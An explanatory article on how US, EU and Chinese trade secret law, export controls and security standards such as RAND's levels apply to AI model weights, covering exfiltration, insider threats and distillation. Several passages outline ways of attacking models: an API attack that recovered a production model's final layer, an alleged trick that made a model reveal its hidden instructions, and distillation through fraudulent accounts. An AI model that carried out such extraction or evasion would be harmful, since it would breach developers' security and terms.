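# Trade secret law, export controls and security standards for AI model weights

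## Model weights and the three kinds of rule that protect them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and predicts the next piece of text. The model's architecture determines which operations happen and in what order. The weights are the values that the program multiplies by, and a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its time, has many billions of them. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to improve the predictions. When training ends, the developer saves the values as a file, which together with the architecture makes up the working model.

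A developer that keeps the weights file to itself has a closed-weight model. Its customers send questions through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model, and they never receive the weights. A developer that posts the file for anyone to download has an open-weight model, but it may still have other secrets that could be stolen. The engineer and law professor John Villasenor (2025) pointed out in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, that a company may publish its weights and still withhold the data, source code and methods that produced them.

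### Why anyone would steal them

Most of what a lab spends on a model goes into producing its weights. A study of weight theft by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The research group Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains in *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's, with wide uncertainty.

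Those figures cover only the final training run, and a lab spends a great deal before it. Epoch AI compared three companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of each one's research computing. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development cost in the 2024 study. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, though that sum covers more than training.

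Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. RAND puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes, and two terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. To use the copy, a thief also needs the model's architecture, which a skilled thief might work out from the structure of the weights, and hardware to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then run the model without the developer monitoring queries or suspending the account, and can train it further, which often erodes the refusals the developer trained in.

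A stolen weights file has limited value because it is a snapshot and does not contain the know-how for building the next model. Its size also helps the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a small one. The architecture, by contrast, is a much smaller piece of information that an engineer can memorize, and many more people need to know it. Most employees who work with the weights only need to run the model, so a lab can put the file behind an interface that lets them do so without reading the whole file. This is why RAND treats the weights as the part of an AI system most worth guarding, and as one of the more practical parts to guard.

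After a theft, the lab still has its copy of the weights and can keep serving customers, but it has lost exclusive use of the model. The theft may therefore go unnoticed. According to RAND, most of the long-running intrusions that state-backed groups specialise in last for years before anyone discovers them. The lab also cannot really get its property back, because a court can order a thief to delete a file, but no one can be sure that it was the only copy.

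### Four events that people call stealing a model

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems where their owner keeps them. An outsider has to start with some kind of break-in. RAND catalogued 38 methods that could help an attacker reach the weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Many are common in computer crime, such as guessing passwords or exploiting unpatched software and badly configured servers. Others involve suppliers, wiretaps or an armed raid. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

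Insiders do not need to break in, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint, which places the device in a USB port behind a television, in a room whose meetings the engineer had no authority to attend. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, as Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. The accusation is unproved, and the charge concerns the interception of speech. The case is evidence that labs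 face insiders who want their secrets, but it shows little about how easily one could copy the weights.

The best-known losses of weights fit neither pattern neatly. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers and Mistral with early customers, and in both cases a copy then appeared online for anyone to download.

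Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. The distiller sends the target model many questions through the interface that paying customers use, stores the answers, and adjusts the new model until it produces similar ones. This transfers abilities to the new model without copying the target's weights. The new model has different weights and may have a different architecture.

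Distillation has become the most visible of the four. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. The agencies allege that the six companies evaded the American companies' regional bans on users through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

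Distillation and theft of the weights file call for different defences, though commentators often describe distillation as theft too. An article on the legal forum Just Security describes people allegedly linked to DeepSeek as "exfiltrating" data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and quotes a security executive on "theft via distillation". RAND also lists distillation among the methods of attack on weights. But securing the file does not stop a distiller, who never accesses it, and a system that flags suspicious customer accounts will not catch an administrator copying the file. Whether distillation legally counts as taking a trade secret is a separate dispute.

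When an owner deliberately publishes its model's weights, nobody has stolen them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China's developers have widely adopted the practice, and that researchers say it is narrowing the gap in capability with the United States. Publication is irreversible in practice. RAND observes that once anyone can download the weights, securing a particular copy no longer has any value. Developers can also publish models trained through distillation. The US agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 model partly on distilled data, so its release of the R1 weights put some of the capabilities of closed American models into a file that anyone may download.

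### Rivals, criminals and states

A rival company wants a model's capabilities without paying to develop them. Using stolen weights is legally risky for a company that sells a product built on them, because its customers, offices and bank accounts are within reach of a lawsuit. Distillation is cheaper, and its legal status is less clear. The six companies in the advisory are some evidence that rivals prefer distillation, but this evidence is skewed because a lab can see distillation in its own customer logs and may never discover that someone copied its weights.

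Criminals already hijack other people's AI models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent that takes over poorly protected models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. These attackers run the models on the victims' hardware, so they do not need to steal the weights. This may well suit most criminals better, since anyone who steals a frontier model's weights must then find the machines to run it. A gang could still sell stolen weights or demand a ransom for keeping them private.

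States are the hardest attackers to keep out. RAND sorts attackers into five grades by the resources behind an operation, and judged eight of its 38 attack methods likely infeasible for the lower three grades but feasible for one or both of the top two. A state that already maintains hacking tools and teams for other purposes pays little extra to aim them at a lab. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Estimates of what the strongest states can do rest partly on judgement. RAND's experts agreed far more closely about weak attackers than about strong ones, and many of those with national security backgrounds said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

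A rival's actions can be hard to distinguish from a state's. The US agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew of the distillation campaigns, a weaker allegation than saying it ordered them.

### A claim, a prohibition and a duty to protect

Suppose an engineer at an American lab copies the weights of a closed model and sends them to a company abroad the next day. Trade secret law, export controls and security standards bear on the copying, the transfer and the lab's handling of the weights in the months before.

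Trade secret law gives the owner of model weights a claim against someone who takes them, provided the weights qualify as a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court, and nearly every state has a similar statute. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 adds criminal penalties, which only prosecutors can seek. These laws apply after someone takes the weights, and they are most useful when the taker can be identified, has assets and lives within reach of an American court. An engineer who takes the weights is more likely to meet those conditions than a foreign intelligence service.

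Export control applies to the engineer's transfer on Tuesday. It prohibits certain transfers of goods, software and technology unless the government has licensed them. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The prohibition applies to whoever makes the transfer, even if the owner consents. If the rules cover the weights, a lab that sends its own weights to its own data centre in another country can violate them, just as the engineer can. The purpose is to keep the technology from certain countries and users, not to compensate a company for theft.

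A security standard covers how the holder of the weights protects them before a theft, including who can read the file, whether an alarm sounds when terabytes begin to move, and whether one person acting alone can copy everything. The best-known standard for weights is RAND's set of five security levels, each defined by how capable an attacker it should withstand. A standard creates a duty to protect the weights only when a statute, a contract or a lab's public promise adopts it. Its effect then depends largely on who can enforce that duty and the consequences of breaching it.

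Other branches of law give weights less protection. Patent law protects inventions, such as a new training method, in exchange for a public description of how they work, and it is poorly suited to a long list of learned numbers. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, and because an automatic process sets the value of each weight, it is unsettled whether weights qualify. Computer-crime law covers outsiders who break in. Its main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without permission, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people do not violate it merely by misusing files they were entitled to open. The Act may therefore not cover an engineer whose job includes access to the weights, or a company that later receives the file without hacking anyone.

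Only the security standard directly specifies how a lab should guard its weights, but the other two kinds of rule may still affect how carefully it does so. An owner that neglects reasonable measures to keep the weights secret can lose its trade secret claim, and a lab that fears an export violation may restrict who can open the file. A lab does not bear all the damage from a theft. It loses its lead and perhaps some customers, but if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear that loss. Such damage to others is called external harm, and a lab that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than the total damage would justify. It therefore matters how much reason, if any, each rule gives a lab to guard its weights better.

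## When weights qualify as a trade secret

A lab that sues over copied weights must show that they were a trade secret when the taker got them. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets the test for both the owner's civil claim and the federal crimes. Business, scientific and technical information of every type can qualify, on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.

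The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, lists secrecy and precaution as separate questions. A lab that leaves its weights on an open server may have no trade secret, even if nobody finds them. A lab also loses the secret once copies circulate freely, however well it guarded the weights. Whether information qualifies is a question of fact that a jury may decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2014), so the outcome of a close case is hard to predict.

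### Numbers that nobody wrote or understands

Weights fit easily within the types of information the definition covers, which include compilations, formulas, programs and codes, however the owner stores them. The Department of Justice's guidance for federal prosecutors, *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls the definition "very broad". The Supreme Court requires only minimal novelty, enough to exclude what everyone in an industry already knows.

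Unlike a recipe or a blueprint, weights have no human author. That is an obstacle to copyright, but Lerner and Passamaneck (2024), in *Untangling The Legal Complexities Of Trade Secrets And AI*, point out that a trade secret needs only a rightful owner. It also doesn't seem to matter that nobody at the lab can explain what most of the numbers do. Villasenor argued that a company can own a secret it does not understand, because the definition depends on what outsiders do not know. He imagined an employee who has an AI system print a description of an algorithm that nobody at the company understands, quits before reading it, and then builds a competing product from it. It would be odd if the company had no claim because its own staff didn't understand the algorithm. The argument is even stronger for weights, since a thief can run the file without understanding it.

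Much of the text that labs train on is public, but information made from public material can still be secret. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) describes a September 2026 ruling, *Apollo Information Systems v. St. John*. A federal court in California found it plausible that a cybersecurity company's system for collecting and analysing data was a trade secret, even though the data included public information.

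The owner must also identify the secret precisely, and AI companies have struggled with this. In *T2 Modus v. Williams-Arowolo* (2023), a federal court in Texas held that phrases such as "machine learning" and "proprietary software" did not identify a secret on their own. A lab whose weights have been taken should find this easier than most owners, because it can point to a particular file. It can also give the court a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that in practice matches no other file.

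### Value to a rival, and the honest ways of finding the numbers

Closed weights are valuable because only the developer can run the model. The cost of training is good evidence of this value, though a court would still ask what someone else could gain from the file. Owners sometimes neglect to prove that their secrets are valuable. In *Double Eagle Alloys v. Hooper* (2025), one of the cases in Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review*, a salesman took 2,660 files from a metals distributor when he left for a competitor. The distributor lost its claim over its pricing model because it offered little evidence that the model had taken effort to develop or gave it an advantage. A frontier lab could use its accounts to show both.

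Until 2016, the statute's test for secrecy depended on what "the public" knew. Congress replaced "the public" with a narrower group, other people who could profit from using or disclosing the information. The change matters for information that specialists know and laypeople do not. If every competing lab already had a copy of some weights, the weights would fail the current test even if the general public had never seen them.

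A competitor may lawfully buy a product and reverse engineer it. With a closed model, the competitor can study only the answers, which reveal very little about the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes what is probably the most successful known attempt to recover a large commercial model's weights this way. The attack queried the public interfaces of OpenAI and Google models. For a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, it recovered a model's final layer, apart from a mathematical change of coordinates, and revealed the model's internal width. It did not recover the many earlier layers. Training a new model, from scratch or by distillation, would not reproduce the weights either. A lab might therefore lose protection for a fact such as its model's width but keep it for nearly all the weights.

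A method that rebuilt a whole model from its answers would put the weights' trade secret status in doubt, and Greenberg Traurig's editors observe that AI has made software much easier to reverse-engineer. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025), the law professor Camilla Hrdy wrote that weights can "potentially" be trade secrets. Her evidence was that AI companies treat them as secrets. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of one model and withheld those of its other ChatGPT models. A court could disagree with the companies, but for now closed weights seem to meet every part of the definition that does not depend on the lab's own conduct.

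### What courts count as reasonable measures

A defendant would probably argue that the lab did too little to keep the weights secret. IPWatchdog's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies 'Reasonable Efforts' Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection* calls secrecy precautions the most contested element of a federal claim and notes that defendants routinely point to poor security. Congress did not define "reasonable measures". Courts require reasonable efforts, "not absolute secrecy", in the words of Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners.

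California's standard jury instruction, which at least one federal court has applied to a federal claim, is a useful guide to what counts as reasonable efforts to keep information secret. Jurors consider whether the company marked the information as confidential, told employees to treat it that way, made them sign confidentiality agreements, kept it in a secured area, and limited access to people with a business reason to see it. They also consider whether the company did anything to protect this information in particular, and whether it failed to take other reasonable measures. The question about particular protection could matter a great deal for weights, because a company-wide password policy gives a frontier model no more protection than any other company file.

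The secrecy measures in decided cases are mostly ordinary. In *Allstate v. Fougere* (2023), an insurer succeeded with passwords, an agreement identifying what was confidential, and rules that limited access to certain agents and ended it when they left. *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets* (Ghiam and Pauling, 2025) recommends similar measures for AI models, along with encryption, multi-factor authentication, hidden watermarks that help trace a copy, and software that flags suspicious access. Any serious lab could adopt all of these measures, as well as the guide's recommendation that departing employees return or destroy whatever they hold.

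At the start of a lawsuit, an owner needs to show very little in the way of precautions to protect a trade secret. In *Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate, Ltd. v. Mayer* (2025), an insurer accused three of its officers of using its pricing software to run a competing business. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Fourth Circuit revived it, relying only on confidentiality and ownership clauses in employment contracts as evidence of precautions. In July 2026 a federal court in Virginia went further in *WeightPack v. Mitchell*, allowing an employer's claim to proceed even though the employee had never signed a confidentiality agreement, as Crowell & Moring's *No Employee NDA?* summarises. At this stage, a judge assumes that the owner's account is true and decides only whether it could amount to a claim. The owner still has to prove it later.

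John Snyder's case failed at that later point in the Tenth Circuit's *Snyder v. Beam Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Snyder had taken a list of more than 40,000 insurance brokers from one employer and emailed it, apparently by accident, to ten people at his next employer. He had not marked the list confidential, password-protected it or asked anyone to sign anything. When he discovered the mistake, he did not ask for the list back, and he told the chief executive that he had shared it on purpose. The court held that no reasonable jury could find his measures adequate, and added that the law requires more diligence than "normal business precautions".

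Snyder had hardly any protection and then endorsed the leak, so he would probably have lost in any court. His case therefore does not really support Greenberg Traurig's reading, which contrasts the two appeal decisions and takes the Tenth Circuit to demand several layers of protection. The remark about normal business precautions matters more for a lab, because a later court could use it to reject a claim from a company that took only the precautions every company takes.

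Rebecca Trinidad's federal claim against OpenAI failed even sooner. Trinidad, who represented herself, accused the company of taking AI development methods she had worked out in conversations with ChatGPT. According to the chamber of commerce EACCNY, the court dismissed the claim for good in January 2026 because she had not alleged any measures to keep the methods secret. Hrdy notes that ChatGPT's ordinary terms include no promise of confidentiality, so a user who types in a secret discloses it to a company with no clear duty to keep it confidential.

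### The unfinished roof in Beaumont

The best-known limit on what an owner must do comes from the Fifth Circuit's *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher* (1970). In March 1969, two photographers flew over a chemical plant DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, and took sixteen pictures for a client they refused to name. Parts of DuPont's secret process for making methanol were visible from above because the plant had no roof yet. DuPont said a skilled person could work out the process from the photographs. The photographers replied that they had been in public airspace and had not broken any law or promise.

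The court sided with DuPont. A competitor may use a secret process that it discovers by its own research or by reverse engineering, but it may not take the process from an owner who is guarding it with reasonable care. The judges thought reasonable care did not require a temporary roof, which would have been an enormous expense to defeat "nothing more than a school boy's trick". They accepted that a court may demand ordinary fences and roofs, but not an "impenetrable fortress" or defences against spying that the owner could not have anticipated, detected or prevented. They reasoned that owners would invent less if they had to spend too much on guarding against spies.

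The decision applied Texas law and long predates the federal civil claim, so it does not settle what the federal statute means. Its reasoning still carries over well to weights, because a court could also consider how foreseeable the threat to them was and how much it would have cost to stop.

### Weights that leave the building

Few labs own all the computers they use, so a frontier model's weights are often stored in another company's data centre. The weights can still be secret if that company has promised to protect them. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their right when they disclose a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential. A lab's contract with a cloud host therefore has to impose that duty, and should specify which of the host's staff may access the weights. Contracts with customers that run the model on their own machines,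 such as banks or government departments, need the same terms. A lab that shares a copy without requiring confidentiality is close to Snyder's position.

A customer may also gain trade secret rights. The statute treats anyone with rightful title to a secret, or a licence in it, as an owner. In *Hwang v. La Colombe Torrefaction* (2026), another ruling that WilmerHale reports, a federal court in Pennsylvania let two exclusive licensees of a company's business system sue the company for allegedly passing secrets to a third party operating in their territory. By this reasoning, a lab that grants someone exclusive rights to a model in one country could face a trade secret claim over its own weights. A cloud host that only stores the weights, with no licence to exploit them, has a much weaker claim to ownership.

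Selling a device with the weights inside is riskier, because every buyer then has a copy. In *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas* (2025), a damages dispute that Greenberg Traurig also covers, the maker of a light sensor had shared its design in confidence and later put the product on sale. Anyone in the trade could have reverse-engineered it in about a week. The Federal Circuit, applying Texas law, held that the design was open to discovery from the day of sale, even though the defendant took almost another year to reverse-engineer it. If a competent engineer could read the weights out of a phone or a robot in a week, a lab should expect them to lose their secrecy just as quickly.

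Encrypting the weights would help them qualify as a trade secret. Hrdy finds that courts give great deference to technical efforts to keep information hidden, such as compiling software into a form that people cannot easily read, and to terms of use that restrict what customers may do. But the protection must actually restrict access. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) discuss OpenEvidence, a medical AI company that accused a rival of using a health worker's identification number to gain access and then tricking its model into revealing its hidden instructions. They warn that if an easily obtained number is enough to get in, a defendant will argue that the system was effectively unprotected. The suit ended without a ruling on this point. Frontier models are too big to run on a phone, so for now the problem of protecting weights on users' devices mostly concerns smaller models.

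### Old models and brief leaks

When a better model appears, the old model's weights stay secret but may lose their value. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes a September 2026 decision by a Texas appeals court on a version of this problem. CreateAI, a former self-driving truck company, had spent heavily on methods for labelling road images to train its neural networks. It accused Bot Auto, founded by its former chief executive, of taking them. Bot Auto was using a newer type of network that needed far less labelling, and the evidence supported the conclusion that CreateAI's methods were not much use to it. The court refused a temporary injunction partly for that reason. As Brown stresses, it did not hold that obsolescence destroys a trade secret.

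Old weights should hold their value better than old labelling methods, because they still run and a buyer who wants a cheap model for routine work may not need the best one. The definition also covers potential value, which could include what a rival would learn about how the lab built the model. The lab's position is weakest when anyone can download an equally good open-weight model for free, because a thief would then gain little from the old file. A lab that retires a model may also stop monitoring the file. If it lets access lists lapse or leaves copies on forgotten servers, it may lose the secret while the weights are still worth something.

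A leak that lasts a day does not automatically end protection. The Tenth Circuit said in *Snyder* that an owner who discloses a secret by accident must take active steps to contain the damage, and it cited an earlier case in which a company kept its protection by having a hearing transcript sealed. After a leak, a lab would need to take the file down, check its logs to find out who downloaded it, and demand that they delete their copies. A day is long enough to copy the whole file, but the secret probably survives if the logs show that nobody did, or that the only person who did can be traced and bound to secrecy. If the file has reached a public file-sharing network, as Meta's weights did in 2023, rivals can easily obtain it and the lab has little left to protect, even if the leak was not its fault.

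### The European and Chinese definitions

An American lab may have to sue in the thief's country, where the definition of a trade secret will be similar to the American one. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement of 1994 requires member states to protect information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The European Union and China both based their rules on the agreement. *Trade Secret Confidentiality Using Artificial Intelligence and AI Tools* (2025), a paper by the trademark association INTA, explains that the agreement lets each country decide what steps are reasonable.

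Article 2 of EU Directive 2016/943 repeats the three requirements almost word for word. Information is secret if people in the circles that normally deal with it neither generally know it nor have ready access to it "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". That wording suits weights, since someone who recovered one layer would still not have the whole. The person lawfully in control of the information must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, whereas the American statute places that requirement on the owner. A licensee or host may therefore find it easier to bring a claim in Europe.

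China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects technical, business and other commercial information that is unknown to the public, has commercial value and is subject to "corresponding" confidentiality measures. The revised law that took effect in October 2025 keeps these elements. In a 2020 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court explained that "the public" means people in the relevant field, much as Congress provided in 2016. The court also expressly instructed judges to consider the secret's commercial value and how well the measures match that value, whereas American courts can consider value as part of the circumstances. A lab that protected a billion-dollar model with ordinary office security might therefore have more trouble in a Chinese court than in an American one.

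Since 2019, Chinese law has let an owner shift the burden of proof by offering preliminary evidence of secrecy measures and of infringement. The accused must then prove that the information was not a trade secret.

### Must a lab be able to keep out a state?

State hackers are the hardest thieves for a lab to stop, and *du Pont* can be cited both for and against requiring labs to try. The photographers' flight in that case was a surprise, but anyone running a frontier lab in 2026 can foresee state hacking. RAND published its catalogue of attacks in 2024, and in 2025 Villasenor told Congress that a government database of labs' security measures would immediately become a prime target for state-sponsored hackers. If *du Pont* excuses owners only from guarding against threats they could not foresee, it does not excuse labs from guarding against state hackers.

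Those who want a stricter duty can also argue that what counts as reasonable depends on the owner. Lerner and Passamaneck list a company's size, sophistication and industry among the factors, and frontier labs are rich and technically expert. Gershenson and Pope expect the required precautions to change with the threat, since those that would have stopped a stagecoach robbery are not enough against digital piracy. The law professor David Levine opposed the federal civil claim before Congress created it, and Elon University's *David Levine publishes scholarship on trade secrecy legislation* reports his fear that it would worsen "a lack of robust cybersecurity". A lenient standard could have that effect, because an owner who needs only a signed agreement to get into court has less reason to buy better security.

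The statute supports the opposite view, that weights can be a trade secret even if their owner could not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Its list of improper means includes "espionage through electronic or other means", and the Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government. If owners had to be able to keep such services out, a successful theft by one of them would tend to prove that there had been no secret to steal, which Congress cannot have intended. The *du Pont* court also excused owners from guarding against threats they could foresee but could not prevent. For any private company, those threats probably include some state operations. Gershenson and Pope expect standards to rise, but they worry about an arms race in which companies spend on protection what they should spend on inventing things.

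The second view describes current law better, but "a careful firm" has to mean one that owns something states want to steal. The court would judge the precautions the lab took before the theft, and a state's success would not by itself show that they were inadequate. The standard is also the same whoever the thief is. If a lab let any engineer copy the whole file unnoticed, that carelessness would count against it whether the thief was a foreign intelligence service or one of its engineers.

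In practice, cost probably decides which defences a lab can omit without losing trade secret protection. Strict access lists, strong logins and an alarm on very large transfers are cheap next to the cost of training, and a jury would be entitled to ask why a lab did without them. They would also make theft by a state harder. Rebuilding a data centre to withstand an armed raid is much more like the temporary roof that the court did not require DuPont to build. No clear rule covers the many expensive engineering measures between these extremes, though a published standard such as RAND's could one day influence what judges expect. Even then, a court would weigh the owner's costs against the value of the owner's secret. The definition does not tell courts to consider harm to others, so a lab does not need stronger security to claim a trade secret just because a stolen model could endanger a hospital.

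## When taking weights is misappropriation, and what the owner can recover

A lab that proves its weights were a trade secret must still prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used them. Under the U.S. Code, acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knows or has reason to know that someone got it by improper means. Disclosing or using it without consent is wrongful if the person got it by improper means, or had reason to know that it came from someone who had done so or who owed a duty to keep it secret. Someone who receives a secret by accident can also become liable by using it after learning of the mistake, unless their position had already changed materially.

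Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. They exclude reverse engineering, independent derivation, and "any other lawful means of acquisition". A rival that trains its own model from scratch has therefore not misappropriated the lab's weights, even if the two models perform identically on every test.

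Ordinary theft of a weights file clearly fits this definition. A hacker who copies the file commits theft and electronic espionage. An engineer with permission to open the file breaches a duty of secrecy by copying it for an outsider. The company that receives it is also liable if it had reason to know where the file came from, and it would struggle to justify believing that an employee could lawfully hand over a closed frontier model. The claim is weaker against someone who downloads the file months later from a public site, because that person may not know its history and the file may no longer be a secret.

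### What the new employer knew

Most trade secret disputes in the AI industry involve people who change jobs, and the former employer often wants to sue the new one, which has more money than the employee. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of obtaining xAI's secrets, including source code, through former xAI staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. The complaint had focused mainly on eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026) quotes her as saying it lacked allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself".

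The second attempt focused on one of them, a senior engineer named Xuechen Li, and also failed. Lin ruled in June that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again.

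xAI also sued Li himself. In February 2026 he faced an FBI investigation alongside that suit, and Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit* describes the bind this put him in. If he answered xAI's questions, his answers could help prosecutors. If he stayed silent, xAI could ask the civil court to draw conclusions from his silence.

A lab whose weights turned up at a rival would probably have a better case against the rival than xAI did. Running a stolen model takes a cluster of expensive chips, so other people at the company would have to help and would probably ask what it was. By contrast, an engineer can carry an idea to a new job in his head, and his colleagues may never learn where it came from. If the court gave the lab access to the rival's servers, the lab could also compare the files directly.

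### Does distillation take a secret?

*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) reports that no published court decision had dealt directly with distillation as of May 2026. A lab that sued a distiller would have to identify its trade secret and show that the distiller had obtained it by improper means.

The lab could name the weights as the secret, but that would make the second step very hard, even though the first would be easy. The distiller never receives the file, and the model's answers reveal almost nothing about its contents. The individual answers are also a poor choice of secret, since the lab sells them to any customer. Tishler quotes a more ambitious theory, in which the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations" that the lab spent billions to create and offers only through controlled access. This is closer to what the distiller wants.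 But a judge may find it too vague, and may see little difference between "learned representations" and the model's general abilities, which every customer can observe. A lab would have a stronger claim if it named a narrower secret. For example, some labs hide the working steps that a model writes before it answers. A distiller who tricked the model into printing them would have obtained particular text that the lab had tried to keep secret.

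The most useful precedent for the labs is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2020. Compulife kept a database of life insurance premiums and offered free quotes from it on a public website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, which would have taken a person thousands of hours. The court held that a compilation of quotes could be a secret even though each quote was public, and that using a bot to collect an "otherwise infeasible amount of data" may well be improper. It compared the bot to aerial photography of an exposed secret, which was held improper in *du Pont*. The court sent the case back to the trial court, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the scraping was misappropriation.

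Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation, but there are two problems. Compulife's quotes came from the information in its database, so someone who collected enough of them had effectively copied part of it, whereas collecting a model's answers, however many, does not reproduce its weights. The court also assumed that the website's open invitation was to human visitors, and that a bot went beyond it. A lab sells API access so that customers' programs can send far more questions than a person could type. Automation alone can hardly be improper in that case, so the lab has to rely on its terms of use or on how the distiller got its accounts.

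OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. A customer who ignores such a term breaches a contract. Tishler considers it an open question whether that breach is also an improper means. The statute lists breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", but a rule against training a competing model is a different duty, because a customer could comply with it while publishing every answer.

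False accounts give the lab a stronger argument, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The distiller would reply that this was reverse engineering, which the ABA's *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017) describes as "uniformly accepted" even when the product contains trade secrets. But under the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, the person must also have acquired the product fairly, for example by buying it on the open market. A company that lied about its identity or location to get an account might not meet that condition.

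Even then, the distiller must have obtained a secret through the lie. If it uses a false name to buy answers that the lab would have sold to an honest customer, it has deceived the lab, but it's not clear that it has taken anything secret. So distillation probably does not misappropriate the weights under current law. A trade secret claim over hidden reasoning or a very large compilation of answers is more plausible, and a claim for breach of contract is simpler than either.

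American officials have spoken as if the question were settled. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built models on "theft". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the government should punish the fraud but leave distillation itself alone, since every AI lab uses it. The statute draws a similar distinction, although fraud supports a trade secret claim only if it yields a secret.

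Proving the facts would be difficult too. Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and he said it was "standard practice" to use other AIs to validate one's own. Tishler points out that validation and distillation both involve sending many structured questions and storing the answers. A lab can see those questions in its logs, but only the defendant's records would show whether the answers went into training. The lab would also have to work out how much of the new model's value came from the answers. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. If he is right, R1's commercial success would be a poor measure of what DeepSeek owed.

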